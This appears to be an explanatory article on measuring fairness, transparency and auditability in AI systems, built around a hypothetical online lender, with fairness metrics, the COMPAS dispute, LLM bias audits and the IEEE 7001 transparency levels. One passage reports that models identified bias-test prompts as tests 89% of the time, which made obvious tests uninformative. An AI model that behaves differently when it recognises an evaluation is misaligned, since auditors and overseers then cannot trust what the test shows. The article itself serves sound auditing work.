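# Measuring fairness, transparency, accountability and auditability in AI systems, and trading them off while the system runs

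## What non-functional values are and how a running system is adjusted

A non-functional value is a quality that a software system should have in how it performs its task, as distinct from the task itself. Speed and reliability are long-standing examples. Fairness, transparency, accountability and auditability have also come to matter for AI systems that make decisions about people. Fairness means that the system treats people and groups justly, though the term has several competing definitions. Transparency is the degree to which a given audience can get the information it needs about a system and its decisions. Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for what the system does and that others can make that party put it right. A system is auditable if someone can reconstruct its actions from trustworthy records, check them against policy and attribute them to whoever took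 them.

No AI system can maximise all of these values at once. A detailed explanation takes longer to produce than a short one, and a full record of every decision contains more personal data than a sparse one. The system's operator has to choose a balance and may have to change it at runtime, meaning while the system is in use.

### Functions and qualities

Engineers write two kinds of requirement for a system. A functional requirement specifies what the system must do in response to some input. For example, a word processor must let its users produce, modify and format documents (Habibullah, 2025, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*). A non-functional requirement specifies how well the system must do its work, such as how quickly or how securely.

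Engineers have fairly settled definitions and metrics for the performance, reliability and usability of ordinary software, but machine learning added to the qualities that matter. A learned model gets its rules from data, so a lender's model can reproduce a bias in past decisions even if no programmer wrote a biased rule. Habibullah attributes the new importance of fairness and transparency to this reliance on data and statistical inference. Some older qualities changed meaning, so that maintaining a learned model, for example, may include retraining it when the data drift. It also became less obvious whether a quality belongs to the training data, the model, its outputs or the wider system. These are different things to assess, since balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions.

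### The international quality models

The standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain a shared vocabulary for such qualities. ISO/IEC 25010, the general model for software and other information technology, has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety (ISO, 2023). The second and current edition, from November 2023, added safety. Each characteristic has narrower parts. "Time behaviour", for example, is a product's capability to meet its requirements for response time and throughput.

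This general model already includes accountability as a part of security. Its definition, which goes back to a 1989 security standard, is that others can trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. This definition is narrow, because a lender could trace every refusal to one version of its model and still have nobody responsible for reversing wrong refusals.

ISO/IEC 25059 extends the general model to AI because AI systems do not always give the same output for the same input and can change their behaviour over time. ISO (2023) published the first edition in June 2023, basing it on the 2011 edition of 25010, which went out of date five months later. ISO lists a second edition as a draft that will replace the 2023 text, and national members finished voting on it on 12 March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the draft, states that AI systems "do not usually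 provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

That draft treats the four values unevenly. It lists transparency under both interaction capability and quality in use, which is quality in real contexts of use. Accountability stays under security with its old meaning. Fairness appears only in a note, as one item in a long list of what "societal and ethical risk mitigation" includes. Auditability has no entry in the table of product qualities; the closest entry is non-repudiation, the capability to prove that an event took place. The model therefore gives organisations a shared vocabulary for qualities but little help in measuring fairness. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25058, covers measures, and ISO is also preparing a second edition of it.

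### A lender, and four terms

Suppose a company makes small personal loans online in the United States. It gets 1,000 applications a week, half from each of two groups, A and B. Suppose also that it knows which group each applicant belongs to, though real lenders often do not. A learned model estimates the probability that each applicant will fail to repay, and approves the loan if the estimate falls below a cut-off. An agent, here a language model that can send messages and use office software, asks applicants for missing documents, tells them the decision and records each step. While the system runs, an employee called the operator can move the cut-off, choose which applications go to a human reviewer, and set how much detail the explanations contain and how much the agent records.

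Suppose the company values transparency towards the applicants it rejects. A requirement turns this value into something the company can meet or miss, in this case that every rejected applicant must get the main reasons within three days. A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number, a grade or a yes/no answer. Here, the metric is the share of rejected applicants to whom the agent sent reasons in time.

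A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a value that nobody can observe directly. The company cannot see whether applicants understand why it refused them, so it counts the letters it sends instead. If every letter goes out on time but says only "insufficient score", the metric is 100% even though the applicants have learned almost nothing.

### The adaptation loop

An operator can supervise a few settings by hand, but in more complex systems this becomes slow and expensive (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025, *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*). This is the main reason for building self-adaptive systems, which modify their own behaviour while they run. Engineers usually divide them into a managed system, which does the work that users want, and a managing system, which adjusts it (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*). At the lender, the screening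 model and the agent make up the managed system.

The managing system runs an adaptation loop called MAPE-K, whose four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge. Li and colleagues credit these functions to a 2003 article by Kephart and Chess, while Mahdavi Hezavehi dates the model to IBM in 2005.

In the first step, monitoring, the software collects data about the system and its surroundings. Over one week, it counts 310 approvals among the 500 applicants from group A (62%) and 255 among the 500 from group B (51%). It also logs waiting times and the number of incomplete records.

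In the analysis, the software compares these figures with the company's goals. Suppose the company has limited the gap between the two approval rates to five percentage points, and the gap is 11. If a statistical test shows that this is more than a week's chance variation, the system is missing its goal, and the software estimates the effect of each available change.

Planning turns the best option into steps. If the company is to send borderline rejections to a human reviewer, the plan has to cover which estimates count as borderline, where the reviewers' hours will come from and when the new rule starts. Execution then only requires the software to change the live settings, after which the next applications follow the new route.

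All these steps use the shared knowledge, which here includes the company's limits, past measurements, and the permitted changes with their predicted effects. A week later the monitor has new counts, so the software can check whether the gap fell as far as predicted, and the loop starts again.

The loop typically runs without people, though Li and colleagues note that people can take part in any of its functions. A lender would be wise to have the operator approve each plan. Otherwise, to improve fairness, the software could change who gets a loan without any named person's agreement, which would reduce accountability.

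### Choosing among options

Analysis is the hard part, because a change that serves one goal often harms another. Mahdavi Hezavehi's example is a service that adds a new provider in order to stay available and then has to pay for it. Such side effects can add up until the system has drifted away from its other goals. The lender's options might look like this, with invented figures:

| Option | Gap in approval rates | Expected losses per week | Typical wait |
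|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current settings | 11 points | $40,000 | 1 hour |
| Send borderline rejections to a reviewer | 4 points | $43,000 | 9 hours |
| Accept somewhat riskier applicants from both groups | 7 points | $55,000 | 1 hour |
| Send a random tenth of applications to a reviewer | 11 points | $41,000 | 5 hours |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. If f₁, …, fₖ are the metrics and lower numbers are better, option x dominates option y when fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. Switching between options on the front to improve one value always worsens another.

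The company can rule out random review because the current settings give the same gap with lower losses and a shorter wait. The other three options form the front. To choose among them, the company has to decide how many dollars or hours a narrower gap is worth, because arithmetic alone can't settle the choice.

The front also depends on which values the company includes. Human review of a random sample gives auditors independent evidence about how the model decides, so adding a fourth column for auditability could return this discarded option to the front.

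### Hard and soft ethics

Some options should be ruled out before that comparison. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) applies the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics to systems that adapt while they run. In the paper, hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable limits set by law, regulation and safety. Soft ethics covers the choices left open within those limits, where several courses of action may be defensible and regulation alone cannot determine which to take. The paper's example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey airspace rules, but people may reasonably disagree about how much it should disturb wildlife or intrude on neighbours' privacy to get better data.

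A hard constraint is a requirement, such as a legal duty, that no trade-off may breach. A soft preference is a priority that people may weigh against others within the hard constraints. The lender therefore removes every option that breaches a hard constraint before looking for the Pareto front. If its five-point limit is hard, review of borderline rejections is the only option left in the table. If the limit is soft, all three options on the front remain available, and the lender might accept a gap of seven points to spare applicants a nine-hour wait.

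The distinction depends heavily on the law, and a lawful practice can still be unfair. A company can set itself a stricter limit than the law requires, but that limit holds only as long as management is determined to keep it.

### When a balance fixed at design time stops fitting

According to Autili and colleagues, most existing methods build in their ethical rules at design time. The lender could do the same by choosing a cut-off that gives a four-point gap in testing and keeping it. Then a large employer closes in a region where many of group B live. More of that group's applicants now have interrupted earnings, the model rates them as riskier, and the gap grows to 11 points even though nobody has changed the system.

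Laws also change, as American lending law did in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. The regulation used to refer to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise such liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The same rule stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic that defines eligibility for special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to disadvantaged groups.

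The rule took effect on 21 July, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautioned that it was unclear whether courts would agree with the bureau's reading. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counted this as the second suit against the rule.

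Suppose the lender had adopted its five-point limit to comply with the effects test. In March the limit worked much like a hard constraint. Since July, on the regulator's reading of federal law, it has been a soft preference, though a court could make it a hard constraint again. Credit programmes for one sex or ethnic group, by contrast, were allowed before and are now forbidden. Code that fixed either the old or the current rules would already be out of date or could become so with the next judgment.

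Priorities change less formally. After a quarter of heavy losses, managers care more about defaults, and an applicant with a broken boiler cares more about the wait than about the explanation. Autili and colleagues call the wider problem ethical uncertainty. Designers cannot observe everyone's ethical expectations in advance, those expectations depend on circumstances, and even a clearly written requirement may have more than one reasonable reading. They propose, as a research agenda rather than a tested system, that designers specify how a system gathers, updates and enforces people's preferences at runtime, with negotiation when those preferences conflict.

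Leaving a balance unchanged has some advantages. Under a fixed cut-off, two people with the same finances get the same answer in March and in September, and an auditor has one policy to check. Every adjustment slightly reduces both advantages. CEN notes that in some systems, high adaptability also makes further unhelpful outcomes more likely because of the system's earlier choices.

Autili and colleagues also want to keep design-time analysis, and the lender can combine it with adjustment at run time. It can decide in advance which settings the loop may change and within what ranges. Only people would change the hard constraints. Every change, whether made by a person or the loop, would go into the audit record, which stores evidence of what the system did, in what context and on whose authority.

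## Measuring fairness

The lender's five-point limit applies to the gap in approval rates between two groups. That gap is one of many fairness metrics, and a model can do well on one and badly on another with the same applicants. Most metrics compare groups, and they differ in which applicants they count. Others compare one applicant with a similar one, or with the same applicant as they would have been in another group.

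### Criteria that compare groups

In a hypothetical batch of 100 applicants from each group, we know who would repay. In group A 60 would, and in group B 30 would. Statisticians call these shares base rates. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay (its true-positive rate) and 20% of those who would not (its false-positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
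| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Would default, but approved | 8 | 14 |
| All approved | 56 | 38 |

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the loan, and G is the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval for someone in group A.

Demographic parity means that the groups receive approvals at equal rates:

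P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender's rates are 56% and 38%, so they differ by 18 points when they should be equal. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) adds a tolerance ε, the largest difference allowed between the two rates. Under the lender's limit, ε is 0.05. Other people use the ratio of the rates, which here is 38/56, or 0.68. That falls short of the "80% rule" that some researchers take from the legal literature, according to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016).

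A fairness test can give different results depending on whether it compares denial rates or approval rates. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that in 2023 American lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for a common type of home loan. The Black denial rate is nearly three times the white one. But if all other applicants count as approved, the approval rates are 83.4% and 94.2%, and their ratio is 0.89, above the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule.

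Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. First, it does not make the lender choose well within each group. The lender could keep its 56 approvals in group A and approve 56 people from group B at random, which would satisfy demographic parity even though about 39 of those 56 would default. Second, it rules out a perfect model, which would approve exactly the 60 people in A and 30 in B who would repay. In its favour, demographic parity needs no information about who would repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want equal proportions or the law may require them.

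A variant called conditional statistical parity compares only applicants who share a legitimate characteristic. Baumeister and colleagues give the example of a university whose admissions look biased overall because men and women apply to different departments, although each department treats them equally. The result depends on which characteristics count as legitimate. After the large employer in group B's region closed, the lender could have compared only applicants with interrupted earnings. The measured gap would then have been much smaller, even though the lender would still have refused the same people.

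Equal opportunity covers only the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues proposed this criterion together with a stricter one, equalised odds, which also requires equal approval rates among people who would default (Y = 0). The lender meets both because it approves 80% of good payers in each group (48 of 60 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B) and 20% of defaulters in each group. A perfect model always satisfies equalised odds, but a model that works well only for the majority does not. A lender can therefore get closer to equalised odds by improving its predictions for the group it predicts worst.

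The lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment records for the 12 good payers it refused in group A and the 6 in group B. To estimate its true-positive rate, it must get outcomes from elsewhere or lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, estimate both demographic parity and equal opportunity for a bank from a stream of its decisions, but only demographic parity can be estimated without repayment data.

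Predictive parity starts from the approved applicants and requires that they repay equally often:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

This probability is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is 48/56 (86%) in group A and 24/38 (63%) in group B, so the lender fails this criterion. An approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in group B, where more than a third of borrowers end up with a debt they can't repay, compared with a seventh in group A.

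Calibration applies to the model's score instead of the final decision. Let S be the estimated probability that an applicant will repay. In Chouldechova's definition, a score is calibrated if for every value s

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires this shared probability to equal s, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. Predictive parity can still fail if the mix of scores among approved applicants differs between groups. Suppose a lender approves 50 people from each group. In group A, 40 score 0.9 and 10 score 0.7, so 43 repay. In group B, 10 score 0.9 and 40 score 0.7, so 37 repay.

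### Why the criteria conflict

The lender's model satisfies equalised odds and fails predictive parity because the base rates differ, and moving the cut-off will not help. Chouldechova showed this with an identity that takes only a few lines to derive. Take a group of n applicants with base rate p. Write FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate, the share of good payers whom the model refuses. The approved applicants then consist of

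n · p · (1 − FNR) people who repay, and

n · (1 − p) · FPR people who default.

By the definition of PPV, the number who default divided by the number who repay is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two counts and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 3/7 × 7/12 × 0.8 = 0.2, which matches the table.

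If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right side of the equation. Unequal base rates therefore produce unequal false-positive rates, unless the lender approves nobody who would default or nobody who would repay. Suppose the lender wants 86% of its borrowers in group B to repay, as in group A, while still approving 80% of the good payers. It can approve only 4 of the 70 defaulters in group B, a false-positive rate of 6% against 20% in group A. Total approvals in group B fall from 38 to 28, so the gap in approval rates grows from 18 points to 28. The lender could not match group A's PPV and false-positive rate instead, because it would have to approve 280% of group B's good payers.

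Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores. They start with three conditions:

- calibration within groups, in their stricter sense;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let good payers have the average score y and defaulters the average score x, in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so that p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to

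x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for group A and 3/7 for group B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning that every good payer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and there would be no conflict. Even a useless method that gave everyone the same score would then meet all three conditions.

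The theorem applies to every way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both of these papers deal with an argument that had broken out in public over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom the authorities in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They then checked which of them the police arrested for a new offence within two years. In this case a "positive" prediction is the unfavourable one, a medium or high risk score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

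| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica* and appealed to predictive parity, which roughly holds in the third row. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. According to Chouldechova, they argued that calibration was the right test and found that COMPAS passed it.

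The two sides were measuring different things, and given the base rates, COMPAS could not have passed both tests. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had ProPublica's overall PPV (61%) and false-negative rate (37%) for both groups, then by Chouldechova's identity its false-positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to produce most of the gap ProPublica reported.

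The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives people rated high-risk a longer sentence. If the rating added ten months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The base rates may also mismeasure crime, because they count arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

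### Meeting several criteria approximately

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners often accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups, and that this weakens the impossibility results considerably. They counted the combinations of false-positive rate, false-negative rate and PPV that two groups could have while staying within a given tolerance. With no tolerance, combinations existed only when base rates were equal, but with a tolerance of five points there were many, provided that the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. More accurate models had more possible combinations.

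The lender's base rates differ by 30 points, and at its present accuracy the model cannot keep the gaps in PPV, true-positive rate and false-positive rate all within five points. Even if group B's true-positive rate rose to 85% and its false-positive rate fell to 15%, its PPV would only reach 71%, about 15 points below group A's. A much better model could meet the tolerance on all three measures. Suppose it approved 48 good payers and 2 defaulters in group A, and 24 good payers and 1 defaulter in group B. Both groups would have a PPV of 96% and a true-positive rate of 80%, and their false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.4%. This agrees with the approximate theorem, since such a model is fairly close to perfect prediction.

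The difficulty also depends on which criteria the lender combines. If it replaces PPV with overall accuracy, its existing model meets all three exactly, because it is right about 80 of the 100 applicants in each group. For this combination Bell and colleagues found a formula. With a tolerance of γ and a difference in base rates of ε, where γ is at most half of ε, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

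4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

For the lender this is 56%, though many of those pairs belong to models too inaccurate to use.

Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the limits on all three original metrics without lowering PPV. In data on 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese lender, where the default rates of men and women differed by 3.3 points, such selections existed whatever share of people was selected. In a diabetes dataset with a difference of 45 points, they existed only when 5–10% of the patients were selected. The search could also fail when the difference was small, as it did for one Ukrainian school exam with a difference of 6.4 points. Because the search had access to the true outcomes, a lender with only application forms may be unable to find a suitable selection even when one exists.

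A lender can also decide which errors matter most. If it mainly worries about turning away people who would have repaid, equal opportunity is the natural choice. If default ruins borrowers, a low PPV in one group may be more serious.

### Criteria that compare individuals

Group criteria are about averages, so a lender can satisfy them and still treat particular people arbitrarily. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines individual fairness as treating people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Let d(x, y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how different two applicants are, and let M(x) be the probabilities of approval and refusal for applicant x. The condition is

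D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the statistical distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between the two approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may be 65% and 60% but not 65% and 45%.

The lender's cut-off violates this condition because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have approval probabilities of 1 and 0. To comply, the lender would have to lower the chance of approval gradually, in effect holding a lottery among borderline applicants. A larger problem is that somebody has to define d, for example by deciding how different a year of unemployment makes two applicants, and much of the disagreement about fairness becomes disagreement about that choice. Checking the condition is also laborious. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out that a monitor has to compare each case with potentially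 all others, which for 1,000 weekly applications comes to 499,500 pairs.

Counterfactual fairness replaces the similar stranger with the same person in another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair if, for every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ_{G←A}(U) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ_{G←B}(U) = y | X = x, G = A)

and likewise for applicants from group B. X is what the lender observes about the applicant, and U stands for background factors that nobody observes directly. The subscript G←B means that the applicant's group becomes B, with all the consequences that this would have had.

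The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership and background factors produce everything else. The analyst uses the observed data to infer the likely background factors, changes the group in the equations, and then recomputes whatever depends on it, including the decision. In one example from the paper, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even though it never uses race. A linear model that uses both colour and race is fair here, and leaving race out creates the unfairness.

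For loans, the definition can be very strict. If prejudiced employers keep some members of group B out of work, and unemployment leads to default, then group membership is one cause of default. Kusner and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly accurate prediction of default would be unfair to use. The lender would have to rely on factors that group membership does not influence. The causal model determines which factors those are, and data alone can rarely show whether the model is right.

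Counterfactual fairness may also add less to demographic parity than it seems to. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

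The Unfairness Score is a simple summary of such comparisons. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as the fraction of people whose predicted outcome would change if their group were different. If changing the group flipped the decision for 7 of the lender's 200 applicants, the score would be 3.5%.

### Testing a language model

If the lender also asks its agent to advise on borderline applications, the group criteria still apply. The lender can run old applications with known repayments through the language model and count errors by group. Most researchers use a simpler method that doesn't require outcomes. They submit two versions of a file that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, then compare the answers. The method comes from experiments in which economists sent employers matched fictitious résumés. It is cruder than counterfactual fairness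 because it changes only the sign of group membership, not the things membership might have caused, such as an applicant's work history.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models in this way on real American job postings. For each model they made 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Only pairs with two different answers carry information about bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, the white-sounding name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name alone in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. McNemar's test shows whether such an imbalance could be chance. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

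χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which here is about 186, when anything above 10.8 would have a probability of less than one in a thousand under equal treatment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

Agarwal and colleagues studied mortgage decisions by changing the neighbourhood instead of the name. They took real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each of 8,373 applications, they made a second version with the same income, loan and debts, but moved it to a mostly white area with a similar relative income in the same city region. Four small open models, of seven to eight billion parameters, then approved or denied each version and chose from nine standard reasons for any denial.

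Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often than the white-area version. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of their white-area versions. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in decisions and would have passed a test of approval rates alone. But when it denied both versions, it gave more reasons for the minority-area one. For Hispanic areas in New York, it chose the vague reason "Other" in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the white-area versions. Regulation B requires specific reasons for a denial, and "Other" gives applicants little they can act on.

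Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding instructions against bias. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models. These results probably overstate what a real lender would see, because the prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

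In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested larger models and, by contrast, found no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons between groups, after correcting for the number of tests. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 basic files each for hiring, consumer credit and medical triage, and varied only the names. The models rated files singly, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked files in sets of four. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference, or more.

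Tests whose purpose was obvious were uninformative. The models always ranked four files equal when only the name differed, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. When asked later what such requests were for, the models described them as tests of bias or fairness 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets in which they had hidden the names among files of varying quality. They could rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier research only for hiring. Their test was not sensitive enough to do so for lending.

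The two studies may disagree because their models differ in size, or because they signalled group membership differently. Agarwal and colleagues gave the models the minority share of the neighbourhood's population as a number, which is much more direct than a name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. The rest of the prompt can also affect the result. In a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions against bias did not remove them.

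Yes-or-no answers can also hide a preference too weak to change the decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a mortgage test that restricts the model to two answers, approve and deny, and records the raw score the model assigns to each. The difference between the scores measures how strongly the model favors one answer, so a researcher can detect a shift between groups even when every decision stays the same.

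A clean result from somebody else's test is weak evidence about the lender's own agent. The lender would do better to test the agent with its own forms and prompts, in the format its reviewers use, and to compare the stated reasons as well as the decisions. As a further check, Vohra and Ravikiran recommend planting a disparity of known size in the data. If the test misses a planted gap of five points, it can't show that the agent stays within the lender's limit.

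## Measuring transparency

Transparency depends on the audience, unlike the gap between two approval rates, which is the same number for every reader. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them, while someone investigating a batch of wrong decisions needs a detailed timeline. Some people want very little information. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank kinds of information about an AI system, such as its training data, audit results and ways to contest an answer. One option was to get "just the answer", with none of this information.

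*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) criticizes researchers for usually inventing a transparency technique before asking whom it helps. Partly for this reason, existing measures assess quite different things. Some rate how transparent a system is to a particular audience, some count the facts a developer publishes, and others test the explanations of individual decisions.

### Grading a system for each audience

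The engineering association IEEE has a standard for the first of these tasks, IEEE 7001-2021, which was published in March 2022 and is still active (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers robots as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder.

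The draft distinguishes five groups of stakeholders:

- users, who need to understand what the system is doing and why;
- the general public and bystanders, who should at least be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine;
- safety certification agencies, which need evidence of how the developer checked the system;
- incident and accident investigators, who need to reconstruct what happened;
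- lawyers and expert witnesses, who draw on all of this and on the company's own procedures, such as its risk assessments.

For each group there is a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level is a yes-or-no test, in which an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has a certain property. Level 1 is something that a well-designed system would normally have already, and the higher levels are deliberately demanding. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened definitions, which the draft applies to robots:

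| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions |
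| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The lender's applicants count as users because they deal with the agent directly. Suppose the company's website has a guide to how it assesses applications, which meets level 1. The guide is not interactive, so the company misses level 2. When a rejected applicant asks why, the agent replies with the main reasons. That meets level 3 if the reasons are true, though a reply of only "insufficient score" should fail. The agent cannot answer questions like "Would you approve me if I borrowed $2,000 instead of $3,000?", so it misses level 4. Users' levels are not cumulative, so a system can reach level 3 without level 2, and the grade for applicants is "1 and 3".

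Now suppose the agent sends approval letters to 40 people whom the screening model refused, and the lender brings in an investigator. The lender has stored every application, every change the operator made to the settings, and every decision and message, all with the date and time. These are the inputs, commands and actions that level 2 requires. The log also contains the model's main reasons, as level 4 requires, but it is in the lender's own format, and level 3 requires a standard one. Investigators' levels are cumulative, so the lender gets only a 2. If a suitable standard format exists, converting the log would raise the grade to 4. The gap between two systems' grades is therefore a poor guide to how much work it would take to close it.

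An organisation can use the scale before or after it builds a system. A System Transparency Specification sets the level that each group needs, and a System Transparency Assessment records the level that an existing system reaches, with the evidence. If the lender makes both, it can compare them row by row:

| Audience | Specified | Assessed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1, 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | Answers to "what if" questions |
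| Incident investigators | 4 | 2 | A standard format for the log |

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the two documents with invented products. In their specification for a hospital vacuum cleaner, they require level 3 for accident investigators and explain that the robot does not need levels 4 and 5 because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Writing down why a higher level is unnecessary lets later readers check the argument. The lender could not make the same argument, because its model learns from data and someone investigating a wrong refusal would want to know the reasons for it.

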